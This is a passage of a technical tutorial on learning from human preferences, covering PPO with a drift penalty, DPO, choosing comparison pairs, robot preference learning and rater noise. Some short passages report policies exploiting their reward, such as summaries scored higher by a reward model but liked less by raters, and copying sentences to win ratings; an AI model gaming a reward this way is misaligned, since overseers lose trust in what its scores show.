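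Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly. From each score the developers subtract a penalty for drifting:

reward = score − β × log(policy's probability of the response / starting model's probability of it)

If β is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write some response, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.30. The change helps only if the response scores more than 0.30 higher than the alternatives. The average of the log term over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model.

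Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from producing the same kind of response every time, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. They tested the second reason by varying the strength of the penalty. Light optimisation produced summaries that raters liked more. With heavier optimisation, raters liked the summaries less and less, even though the reward model predicted that they would like them. Eventually, the summaries that the reward model scored higher tended to be the ones raters liked less.

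With a suitable penalty, the method worked well. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only imitated examples, the figure was 43%. Raters also preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. After training, developers can collect comparisons of the new policy's responses and repeat the process, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models trained on demonstrations.

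### Why pairs from one ranking stay together

Neural networks update their weights after each small batch of training examples. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so pairs from the same ranking ended up in different batches. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, fitting the training pairs at the expense of accuracy on new ones. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so one pass could use the same text for eight separate updates.

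They solved this by putting all the pairs from a ranking into the same batch and averaging their losses, so each ranking contributes to one update. This also takes less compute, because the network processes each of the nine responses once and reuses their scores for all 36 pairs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that without averaging, a prompt with nine responses would also count six times as much as a prompt with four, because it produces more pairs.

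### Training without a separate reward model

The full procedure is expensive and often unstable, since the developer has to train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy on the comparisons directly. Their method, DPO, starts from the target of penalised training that Dumoulin and colleagues describe. With q(A) for the probability that the starting model writes response A, and r(A) for the reward, the best possible policy writes A with probability

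p(A) = q(A) × e^(r(A)/β) / Z

The rescaling factor Z is a sum over every response that the model could possibly write to the prompt, so computing it is impractical. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward that would make a given policy the best one:

r(A) = β log(p(A)/q(A)) + β log Z

Response B to the same prompt has the same Z. Subtracting one reward from the other therefore removes it:

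r(A) − r(B) = β log(p(A)/q(A)) − β log(p(B)/q(B))

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the right-hand side for the gap between scores and minimise the usual −log P(winner beats loser), but training now adjusts the policy's own weights. No separate network has to predict a score, because the policy implies one through how far it has moved from the starting model.

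Suppose training has doubled the probability of A and halved the probability of B. With β at 1, the implied odds that A is preferred to B are 4 to 1, or 80%. With β at 0.1, the same change implies only 53%, and reaching 80% would require A's probability to grow about a million-fold relative to B's. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so making each word in a 100-word response 15% more likely multiplies the response's probability by about a million.

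Each training step makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and the step is larger when the implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

DPO removes the reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumptions. Each response to a prompt still has one implied score, and the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference between their scores. No policy can therefore imply scores that fit a cycle. DPO also pools all raters into one population and treats their judgments as independent. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version for full rankings, but it uses Plackett–Luce and so makes the same assumptions.

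DPO also has no finite best fit when A won every comparison with B. The loss keeps falling as the probability of B approaches zero, whatever the value of β. Raheja and Pochhi describe a variant, identity preference optimisation, that avoids this by training towards a fixed gap between A and B instead of an ever larger one.

A policy trained with DPO can still make errors on unfamiliar responses, as a reward model does, because it is also a network that has to generalise from a limited set of pairs. Raheja and Pochhi overstate DPO's advantage when they write that it eliminates these errors. The original form of DPO trains on a fixed dataset, so no one judges the new responses that the policy starts to write during training. Their survey cites a proof that methods of this kind need data covering whatever any policy might write, while reinforcement learning that samples from the current policy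 needs data covering only what the best policy would write. Online DPO reduces the problem by collecting new comparisons of the policy's own responses during training.

### Choosing the next pair

When developers collect comparisons during training, they can also choose which pairs to show. They can pick the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, with a predicted win rate near 50%, but a prediction can be 50% for two reasons.

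Suppose a developer knows that one of A and B wins 90% of the time but doesn't know which. The predicted chance that A wins the next comparison is 50%. If the rater picks A, the probability that A is the stronger response rises from 50% to 90%. The verdict provides 0.53 bits of information, where one bit would settle which response is stronger. Now suppose hundreds of comparisons have already shown that C and D win equally often. The prediction is again 50%, but neither verdict would change the developer's mind, so the comparison provides nearly 0 bits. Methods that select comparisons by expected information therefore choose A and B. To use these methods, a developer has to estimate how uncertain the reward model's scores are, for instance by training several versions and seeing where their scores differ.

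A pair's value also depends on which pairs came before. In the toy model, a thousand more comparisons of A and B would not separate the effect of the analogy from the effect of length, but one comparison of two responses that both have an analogy and differ in length would begin to separate them. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies a statistical version of this idea, D-optimal design, to the last layer of a reward model. It looks for the pairs that maximize the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which records how precisely the comparisons determine each combination of weights. The determinant is zero if any combination remains completely undetermined, which is the case when all the comparisons are of A and B. The matrix also weights each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted win rate, so an even pair counts about 25 times as much as one with a 99% favourite.

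Learning every score precisely can still waste comparisons, because a developer who only wants good responses has little reason to find out which of two poor ones is worse. In a duelling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. It tries to focus on the best options while still testing others that might turn out better. A common strategy, Thompson sampling, draws a random score for each response from the range still consistent with the data and favours the responses with the highest draws. The learner can therefore pick a response either because its estimated score is high or because that score is uncertain.

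Training can call for the reverse of either approach. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) proposes pairing the responses with the highest and lowest random draws to get a large difference in quality. The reasoning is that a policy learns more from the contrast between two responses than from how good they are. The developer learns little about the scores from such a pair, since the outcome is fairly predictable, but the pair may still be useful for training the policy.

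### What query selection has achieved

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on a varied set of 200,000 prompts. Their algorithm updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons and used estimates of its own uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it did as well as ordinary RLHF with 200,000. They report that earlier work achieved gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts. They extrapolate that their method with a million comparisons would do as well as ordinary RLHF with a billion.

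Part of the tenfold gain comes from changes other than how pairs were chosen. The ordinary method compared only responses from the starting model, while the new one kept sampling from the improving policy. The new method also added a small constant bonus to each training signal, which prevented the collapse seen in earlier online methods. A larger reward model replaced human raters, making choices at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and the same model judged the results. The experiment therefore leaves out rater fatigue, cycles and every other departure from the Bradley–Terry model.

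A month later, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, reported that active selection barely helped. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, using reward models and GPT-5 models as judges, and compared random selection of pairs with selection by an algorithm. The algorithm picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were most uncertain, then the pairs with the widest gap in implied reward. Its win rates were no better than random selection's, and each update took about 20 times as long.

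Selecting pairs did help preserve general abilities when Gemma-2B, one of the smaller models, was trained to be harmless. In some runs with random pairs, its average score on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, but it hardly changed with selected pairs. Win rates alone would not have shown this damage. With the weakest judge, some policies won over 90% of their comparisons with the starting model while losing more than 10 points on the benchmarks.

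The two results are compatible. Asghari and colleagues measured their gain against a method that never updated its pool of responses, whereas Oh and colleagues gave both of their methods fresh responses and varied only the selection. The selection rules also differed. One picked the widest gap in implied reward, and the other picked the most informative comparison. Oh and colleagues tested one rule and note that others might do better. The 20-fold increase they report is in computing time, which matters less when each comparison requires an expert to read two long reports.

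Other recent work favours selection, at least in controlled settings. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a method with a mathematical guarantee on the number of comparisons it needs, and reports consistent improvements over existing methods in reward-model accuracy and in picking the best of several responses. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) tests selection for DPO in a simulation with known rewards. When the starting model gave certain responses much higher probability than others and the differences in reward were small, sampling pairs from that model worked poorly, and choosing informative pairs led to a much better policy. Developers usually sample responses from the model, so they may use most of their comparisons on responses it already writes often and learn little about rarer ones that might be better.

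Choosing which pairs to compare is harder when an LLM judge replaces the raters. If the judge favours long responses, its choice between two responses that differ in both length and accuracy reflects both that bias and the quality people care about, no matter how uncertain the outcome was beforehand. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) therefore accounts for differences between the judge and people when choosing comparisons, to estimate the scores people would give.

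## Preference learning in robots, and what carries over to language models

Researchers developed RLHF on simulated robots and video games before applying it to large language models. Some behaviours they wanted to teach, such as a good backflip, are easy for most people to recognise but hard to reward with a formula. A robot rewarded for height may just jump, and one rewarded for rotation may roll along the floor. Demonstrating the movement is also hard when the robot has only one leg, because no person moves like that.

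In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by asking people which of two short clips of its movement was better. They used these choices to train a reward model, which then scored the robot's behavior. Having a person score everything the robot did would have been impractical, because this kind of training can take thousands of hours of practice.

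### From short clips to a backflip

At each small time step, a simulated robot's policy receives an observation, such as joint angles and speeds, and chooses an action, such as how hard to turn each joint. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program written by an engineer gives a reward at every step, and the policy learns to maximize the total. Christiano and colleagues replaced that program with a neural network trained on comparisons of trajectory segments, which are clips of behaviour lasting one or two seconds.

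Three processes ran in parallel. In the first, the policy practised while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more of the predicted reward. The second showed raters pairs of clips from this practice, and they could pick one, call them equal or decline to compare them. The third kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far, counting a tie as half a win for each clip and ignoring the pairs that raters declined.

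The rater judges a clip as a whole, but the reward model scores each time step, so Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards within each clip and applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the totals. Suppose, for simplicity, that each clip has three steps. The reward model gives the steps of clip A 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, for a total of 1.5, and the steps of clip B 0.4, 0.1 and 0, for a total of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 73%. (The full formula also includes a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.) If the rater picks B, training lowers the rewards for steps like those in A and raises them for steps like those in B.

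Christiano and colleagues usually trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their rewards. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most. Disagreement helps distinguish pairs the models haven't yet learned to judge from pairs that are nearly equal in quality. The researchers called this rule crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

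The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks for which engineers had already written a reward. The learner never saw this reward, but they used it to measure the results. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. Raters took three to five seconds per pair. On one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, human choices worked better than error-free choices computed from the true reward, apparently because the instructions asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

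Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the policy improved substantially on most of the seven games and beat ordinary reinforcement learning on Enduro, a driving game. On Q\*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

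The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a rater's time. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers did the rating themselves for these tasks and had no true reward to check the results against, so the results can only be judged from the videos.

### Choosing queries when the reward is simple

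In the same year, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, which focused on choosing informative pairs. Their reward was a weighted sum of a few features that engineers had picked, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, so the comparisons were needed only to learn the weights. Most such methods for robots relied on hand-coded features like these, according to *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021).

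Sadigh and colleagues' rule, called maximum volume removal, starts by treating every combination of weights as equally plausible. Suppose the car in clip A is faster and the car in clip B keeps further from other cars. Picking B makes all the combinations that put speed first less plausible, and picking A does the reverse. The rule chooses the pair for which even the less informative answer removes as much plausibility as possible. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people each answered 150 queries chosen by a version of this rule. About 70 answers were enough to produce driving that looked safe and sensible, while random queries did poorly because many were redundant.

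The rule can give its highest score to a query that reveals nothing. If the two clips are identical, the rater picks each one half the time whatever the weights, so either answer halves the plausibility of every combination of weights. No pair can guarantee the removal of more than half, so this query gets the top score. Its expected information, the measure described earlier for language models, is zero. In simulations, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that choosing queries by expected information required fewer answers to learn the weights.

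Seventy comparisons were enough partly because engineers had already chosen the features the reward could depend on. When Katz and colleagues let a neural network learn an additional feature from the comparisons, the reward predicted people's choices better, so the engineers had missed something that affected those choices.

### The move to text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, including Christiano, applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They asked raters to pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two, so each reading of a prompt covered more options. The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen response comes first, which is the first fraction in the Plackett–Luce formula. They also added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and this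 penalty later became standard.

Two of their four tasks were about style. The policy continued a passage from a book, and raters picked the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive continuation. After training on 5,000 judgements, raters preferred the trained policy to the original model in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 judgements brought no clear improvement. The researchers also trained a policy to score well on a classifier of positive and negative product reviews. Raters preferred the policy trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time, so human choices were a better source of reward than the nearest automatic substitute.

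In the other two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and news articles, the policy learned to copy. After 60,000 judgements, it copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But they preferred a copy of the first three sentences to the policy's summary for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

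A summary can easily be accurate if it copies sentences from the source. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each set and found no unsupported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. For a model trained to imitate human summaries, the figures were 8 and 19. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspected that some raters checked for copied sentences because it was quick. The raters also had a different idea of a good summary from the researchers. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, raters and researchers agreed 46% of the time, while two researchers agreed about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 25% agreement.

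### How robots and text differ

Comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the scores, which is a problem for a robot that collects reward at every step. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. A three-step route totals −3 and a ten-step route totals −10, so the shorter route is better. If we add 2 points to every step, the totals become 3 and 10, and the robot scores highest by never reaching the goal. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount from this change, so any set of comparisons between such clips fits both rewards equally well. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing episodes of variable length. Ziegler and colleagues' reward model gave one score to a whole response. Adding a constant to that score is harmless, because a long response gains no more than a short one.

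Rewarding every step also makes it hard to work out which actions deserve credit for a result, a problem called credit assignment. A three-step clip with a total reward of 3 might have rewards of 1, 1 and 1, or 5, −1 and −1. Both fit the rater's choice equally well but would train the policy differently. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAWS* that most methods train the reward on whole clips but then use it on single steps, where no comparison has tested it. Their method gives every action in a clip a weight that depends on the clip's total reward.

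In ten simulated manipulation tasks with 500 comparisons each, policies trained on the total score of each clip succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 63% or 67% for policies trained on the scores of single steps, depending on the type of network. When Taranovic and colleagues learned the scores from 64-step clips but trained the policy on shorter pieces, success fell steadily, from 78% with 64-step pieces to 64% with 8-step pieces. The labels came from an expert policy instead of people. Training on clip totals also works best when clips are good or bad throughout, which was common in this data because each clip came from one of four policies of different skill. If a clip mixed good and bad actions, the method would give them all the same weight.

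Ordinary RLHF on text mostly avoids this mismatch because the reward model both learns from and scores whole responses. It still doesn't solve credit assignment. If a good answer contains one false sentence, the score doesn't show which sentence to change.

Training is also harder on a physical robot, because someone needs to reset it and an untrained policy can be dangerous. Christiano and colleagues' robots were all simulated, so they could fall over as often as necessary. For an Atari game, they estimated the cost at about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) reduce the feedback needed by starting from a rough reward and using comparisons only to learn a correction to it. The rough reward can be written by an engineer or a language model, or learned from demonstrations. In a simulated button-pressing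 task, they started with a reward learned from demonstrations. The policy succeeded 100% of the time when they used comparisons to learn a correction, but 20% when they used comparisons to retrain the reward itself. They trained their policies in simulation before testing them on a real arm.

A language model can easily generate a thousand responses to the same prompt, but a physical robot can rarely return to exactly the same situation. Christiano and colleagues' clips usually began from different positions, so one clip might look better only because it started better. *CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the text setting by drawing four possible paths on the same camera image and asking people to compare them in pairs. Its 187,920 images, with six pairs each, gave over 1.1 million comparisons. Two people judged each image and agreed 79.3% of the time. Training on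 their choices raised a four-legged robot's rate of reaching its goal by 28.9 percentage points when the policy imitated the winning paths, and by 35.6 points when it learned from a reward model. However, the raters saw only the drawn paths, not what would have happened if the robot had followed them.

Christiano and colleagues' policies also started with random movements, so raters first had to compare one random movement with another, whereas GPT-2 could already write English. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters only about style and relied on the drift penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. This is probably why so few judgements were enough for the style tasks. The difference has since narrowed because robot researchers now often start from policies trained on recorded demonstrations.

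Finally, raters of robot clips and raters of text can miss different things. A clip does not show how much force a motor uses, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for excessive force from the true reward before measuring success. The camera's view can also mislead raters, as when a robot hand only seemed to grasp a ball. Someone rating a text can read all of it but may be unable to tell whether it is true.

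### Reward or regret

Adding up the rewards in a clip assumes that raters prefer whichever clip collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return and argue that people judge something else. In their view, raters prefer the clip whose actions fall less far short of the best available. They call the shortfall regret. When chance plays no part, it is

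regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from the end)

Here the best total is what an ideal policy would collect from that point until the task is over.

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a customer's door. In clip A, the robot starts ten steps from the door and takes two steps towards it. In clip B, it starts four steps from the door and takes two steps away, picking up a coin worth 1 point. The detour adds at least two steps, so the robot loses more points than it gains from the coin.

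| | Reward in the clip | Best total from the start | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | −2 | −10 | −8 | 0 |
| Clip B | −1 | −4 | −6 | 3 |

The robot in clip B collects more reward, so the partial return model gives clip B a 73% chance of being preferred. The regret model gives clip A a 95% chance, because its robot did everything right. Most people would probably also pick A. When chance plays a part, Knox and colleagues measure regret by an action's expected result, so buying a lottery ticket is still a mistake even if the ticket wins.

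To see which model better fits real choices, Knox and colleagues taught people on Mechanical Turk a similar game, in which a van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep. Participants practised driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding those who had not understood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average log loss per choice was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the partial-return model typically gave the chosen clip a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. The regret model fits better, but neither predicts individual choices well.

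Knox and colleagues designed the game so that the best route was hard to find, and they chose some pairs specifically to help the partial return model, so the test did not favour the regret model. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to better policies. Some of Christiano and colleagues' results fit the same view. In Enduro, for example, raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, even before it earned points.

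The regret model has its own weakness because it assumes raters can recognise good decisions. A rater who doesn't know the shortest route, for example, can't tell how far a driver has strayed from it. Computing regret also requires estimating what the best policy would achieve, which isn't necessary when adding up rewards.

The two models make the same prediction when someone compares two single responses to the same prompt. The highest total reward possible from the start is the same for both responses because they share a prompt, and the highest total possible from the end is zero because nothing follows either one. Both predictions therefore depend only on the difference in reward between the responses. Knox and colleagues prove this for any two clips that start in the same situation and finish the task, provided that chance plays no part.

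In a longer conversation, the two views can disagree. Suppose a user asks which laptop to buy. Response A names one immediately, which is worth 2 points, and the rest of the conversation adds nothing. Response B asks about the user's budget, which is worth 0 by itself but leads to advice worth 5. Raters who judge by immediate reward should choose A 88% of the time, while raters who judge by regret should choose B 95% of the time, because A falls 3 points short of the best available outcome and B reaches it. Knox and colleagues also note that if raters judge single responses by immediate reward, their choices contain no information about how much later turns should count. The regret view therefore seems better suited to conversations, as long as raters can foresee where each response will lead, but the van experiment does not show whether they can.

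### Named qualities, longer rankings and a robot arena

Robot tasks have become longer since 2017, which makes it harder to say which attempt was better overall. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) describe two attempts at putting toast on a plate. In one, the robot drops the toast. In the other, it delivers the toast but handles it with its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. Raters named the qualities that mattered, such as speed or carefulness, and chose a winner on each. A single reward model takes the video and the name of a quality as input and scores the attempt on that quality. The policy learns from all the scores without merging them into one.

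For the toast task, 295 pairs of attempts produced 1,477 judgements under 41 different names. Each judgement took less time than an overall verdict because a rater could watch two videos once and then answer several questions about them. On four tasks with a real robot arm, the method beat the next best by an average of 38 percentage points. The policies could also combine qualities in new ways. In one simulated task, the robot in the demonstrations put a nut on the left peg quickly and on the right peg slowly, but the policy learned to put it on the right peg quickly.

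The real-robot results come from 20 attempts per method on each task. In the simulated task of arranging objects, judging qualities separately led to 84% success, compared with 79% for the same number of overall verdicts, a difference within the margin of error. Separate judgements seem to help most when speed, care and completion conflict, and conflicts between qualities are also common in long written answers.

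Asking for a ranking is another way to get more information from each query, and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can supply one without fatigue. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot by how close it was to finishing a task. They trained some reward models on the whole rankings with the Plackett–Luce loss and others on the same rankings split into pairs. No difference between the two remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. With five training runs per method, the standard errors were often above 10 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

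Ranking several images instead of comparing two did not consistently improve results either. The best ranking size with the Plackett–Luce loss gave 86% success at opening a drawer, 54% at closing a door and 41% at pressing a button, compared with 89%, 39% and 38% for pairwise choices. The true reward gave 86%, 100% and 88%, so on the door and button tasks the quality of the judge's verdicts, or the use of still images, may matter more than the format of the verdicts.

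Robotics researchers also use pairwise comparisons to rank finished policies. Laboratories have different rooms, objects and lighting, so their success rates are hard to compare. *RoboArena* (2025) applies Chatbot Arena's method for ranking language models to robots. Evaluators at different sites choose their own tasks and compare two policies at a time. The first study made more than 600 comparisons among seven general-purpose policies on real robots, and reported a more accurate ranking than conventional testing at a central site.

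Six hundred comparisons are few by the standards of a chatbot leaderboard. Seven policies make 21 pairs, so each pair gets about 29 comparisons if they are evenly spread. A policy that wins 60% of the time against another would lose most of 29 comparisons about one time in seven. Combining all the results helps, since each policy appears in about 170 comparisons, but policies of similar quality will remain hard to rank.

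### What carries over

The best-supported lesson from robots is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, the policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues found a similar benefit for summaries. Raters preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons to one trained only on the original model's responses for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. Fresh comparisons made no difference for the style tasks, perhaps because the policy had less to learn. Collecting comparisons during training was awkward with text, since poor ratings could enter training before anyone noticed them. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting comparisons in batches between rounds of training.

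The Bradley–Terry loss also carries over, along with its assumption that every clip or response has a single score. Researchers have also tried self-play methods without this assumption on robot control tasks. Selecting informative pairs has a mixed record in both fields. It worked well for Sadigh and colleagues, who used a few weights to describe everything the driver might want. Large reward models can't be reduced to a few such weights, and their uncertainty estimates are less reliable.

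The number of comparisons needed to train a robot doesn't predict the number needed for a language model. The driving study needed about 70, the simulated robots 700, the style tasks 5,000 and the summaries 60,000. These figures depend on how much the engineers had built in, what the policy could already do and how subtle the judgements were. An hour of rating taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, but it may not be enough to teach a language model a given behaviour.

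Much of the robot research that seems irrelevant to single answers may matter for language models that act over many steps, for example by searching the web, running code and correcting their mistakes. A rater who compares two such runs gives one verdict on perhaps a hundred actions, so credit assignment, or working out which actions made a run better or worse, becomes as hard as it is for a robot. If the developer then rewards each action separately, an error in the reward's zero point could encourage the model to take unnecessary steps. Clip-level training and the regret model both address parts of this problem, but Taranovic and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots and Knox and colleagues tested theirs on grid games, so we don't yet know whether either would help a language model.

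## Random error in judgements and what it does to scores

Random error is the part of a judgement that would vary if the same rater judged the same pair of responses again. If a rater picks A on Monday and B on Thursday, random error affected at least one of the two choices. A consistent difference between raters is not random error, because it would persist if they judged the pair again.

Some random error comes from pairs of almost equally good responses, where the choice can depend on which paragraph the rater happened to read more carefully. Some comes from lapses of attention, such as clicking without reading, which are as likely on an obvious pair as on a close one. Some comes from pairs that are hard to judge even though one response is much better. For example, if two 40-line proofs reach the same conclusion but one divides by zero in line 31, that proof is worthless, yet a hurried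 rater may well pick it.

The Bradley–Terry model allows for a rater sometimes picking the worse of two responses, especially when they are close in quality. If a rater picks the worse one 45% of the time, a developer can infer that the gap is small.

The model can account for difficulty only in part. If all the responses to one prompt are hard to tell apart, a reward model can place their scores closer together and still predict the win rates correctly. The gaps between scores then reflect how easy the differences are to see as well as how large they are, so the gap between a worthless proof and a sound one may be smaller than the gap between a dull poem and a lively one. If only some pairs under a prompt are hard, there may be no set of scores that fits every pair. The model can't account for lapses at all, because its predicted win rate approaches 100% as the gap grows, while a careless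 rater will sometimes pick the worse response however large the gap is.

### The lapse model

Suppose raters answer 20% of questions by flipping a coin and judge the rest properly. Half of the coin flips favour each response, so for a true win rate p,

observed rate = 0.8 × p + 0.1

A true 90% preference shows up as 82%, which shrinks the score gap by 31%, from 2.20 to 1.52. A true 75% preference shows up as 70%, which shrinks the gap by 23%, from 1.10 to 0.85. No preference can show up as more than 90%, and a true 99% preference shows up as 89%, which cuts its gap by more than half, from 4.60 to 2.11.

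Because large gaps shrink more than small ones, the odds no longer multiply. In the earlier example, A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time and A beat C 90% of the time. With lapses, the rates are 70%, 70% and 82%. The odds for the first two pairs are 2.33 to 1 each, which multiply to 5.4 to 1, but the observed odds for A over C are only 4.6 to 1. The recorded choices therefore violate the Bradley–Terry model, even though the raters follow it whenever they are paying attention. Fitting the model to equal numbers of all three comparisons puts A 277 Elo points above C, compared with 382 without lapses.

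Lapses, in which a judge picks at random, pull every win rate towards 50% without taking it past. This can reverse the order of two responses that were compared with different responses. Suppose that without lapses A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, so A's strength is 81 times C's. D has been compared only with C and beats it 99% of the time, so D's strength is 99 times C's and D is better than A. If judges lapse 20% of the time, the odds for A over B and B over C fall to 4.6 to 1, which makes A about 21 times as strong as C. The odds for D over C fall to 8.3 to 1. A, B and C stay in the right order, but A now ranks well above D. More comparisons of the same pairs would only make this wrong order look more certain.

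A developer can add a term to the model for lapses, as Christiano and colleagues did for robot clips by assuming a 10% chance of a random answer. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95% and limits the effect of one careless answer. If clip A's score is 10 higher than clip B's and the rater picks B, the ordinary loss is about 10, and training moves the two scores together almost as strongly as it can. With the extra term, the loss is about 3 and training barely changes the scores, because a lapse is a much more likely explanation than a small error in them. The drawback is that if the scores really are that wrong, correct answers will be slow to fix them.

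### What an agreement rate leaves open

Researchers usually report how noisy their raters are as an agreement rate. If each rater independently picks output A over output B with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 73% could therefore come from a dataset in which every pair splits raters 84 to 16, or from one in which raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and equally likely to pick either output on the other 54%, since 46% plus half of 54% is also 73%.

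Extra raters are useful in the first dataset, where every pair splits 84 to 16, because the majority of three raters picks the more popular response 93% of the time. They add nothing in the second, where 54% of the pairs are coin flips and raters all agree on the rest. The best possible reward model could match a new rater's choice 84% of the time in the first dataset and 73% in the second, so the rate at which raters agree with each other is not always a ceiling on a model's accuracy.

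A developer needs at least four raters per pair to tell a dataset in which every pair divides raters 84 to 16 from one that mixes unanimous pairs with coin flips. Three raters would all agree on about 60% of pairs in either dataset. Four would split two against two on 11% of pairs in the first and 20% in the second.

Agreement rates have changed little since the first language-model projects. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues reported that two researchers agreed on 73% of summary pairs, and that raters agreed with researchers on 77%. In 2022, the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. The more recent rates cited earlier, 71.4% for AI-written research reports and 79.3% for robot paths, are similar.

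In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three PhD students compared responses to 300 prompts in Chinese. Any two students agreed on between 76.7% and 80% of pairs. They could also call a tie, which makes chance agreement less likely than with two options. Six LLM judges agreed with one another more often, on 89.6% to 96% of pairs.

This doesn't mean the models were more accurate, since judges with similar training can make the same mistakes. One student agreed with a model on 90.3% of pairs but with the other students on only 78.7% and 80%. This could happen if the model tended to pick the response most people prefer. In the 84-to-16 dataset, a judge who always picked the majority's choice would match each rater 84% of the time, while the raters matched one another 73% of the time.

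### Adding noise on purpose

Researchers measure how much harm random error does by starting with choices they treat as correct and corrupting a known share. Flipping 10% of answers has the same effect as replacing 20% with coin flips, because half of the coin flips would have been right anyway.

Some simple arithmetic shows what to expect. As explained earlier, about 16 correct comparisons can tell a 75% win rate from an even split. Flipped answers bring the observed rate closer to 50%, so the same certainty takes more comparisons:

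| Answers flipped | Observed rate for a true 75% | Comparisons needed, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 16 |
| 10% | 70% | 25 |
| 20% | 65% | 44 |
| 30% | 60% | 100 |
| 40% | 55% | 400 |
| 45% | 52.5% | 1,600 |

Raising the share of flipped answers from zero to 10% requires nine extra comparisons, while raising it from 40% to 45% requires another 1,200. We should therefore expect training to tolerate moderate noise and then deteriorate quickly as noise increases.

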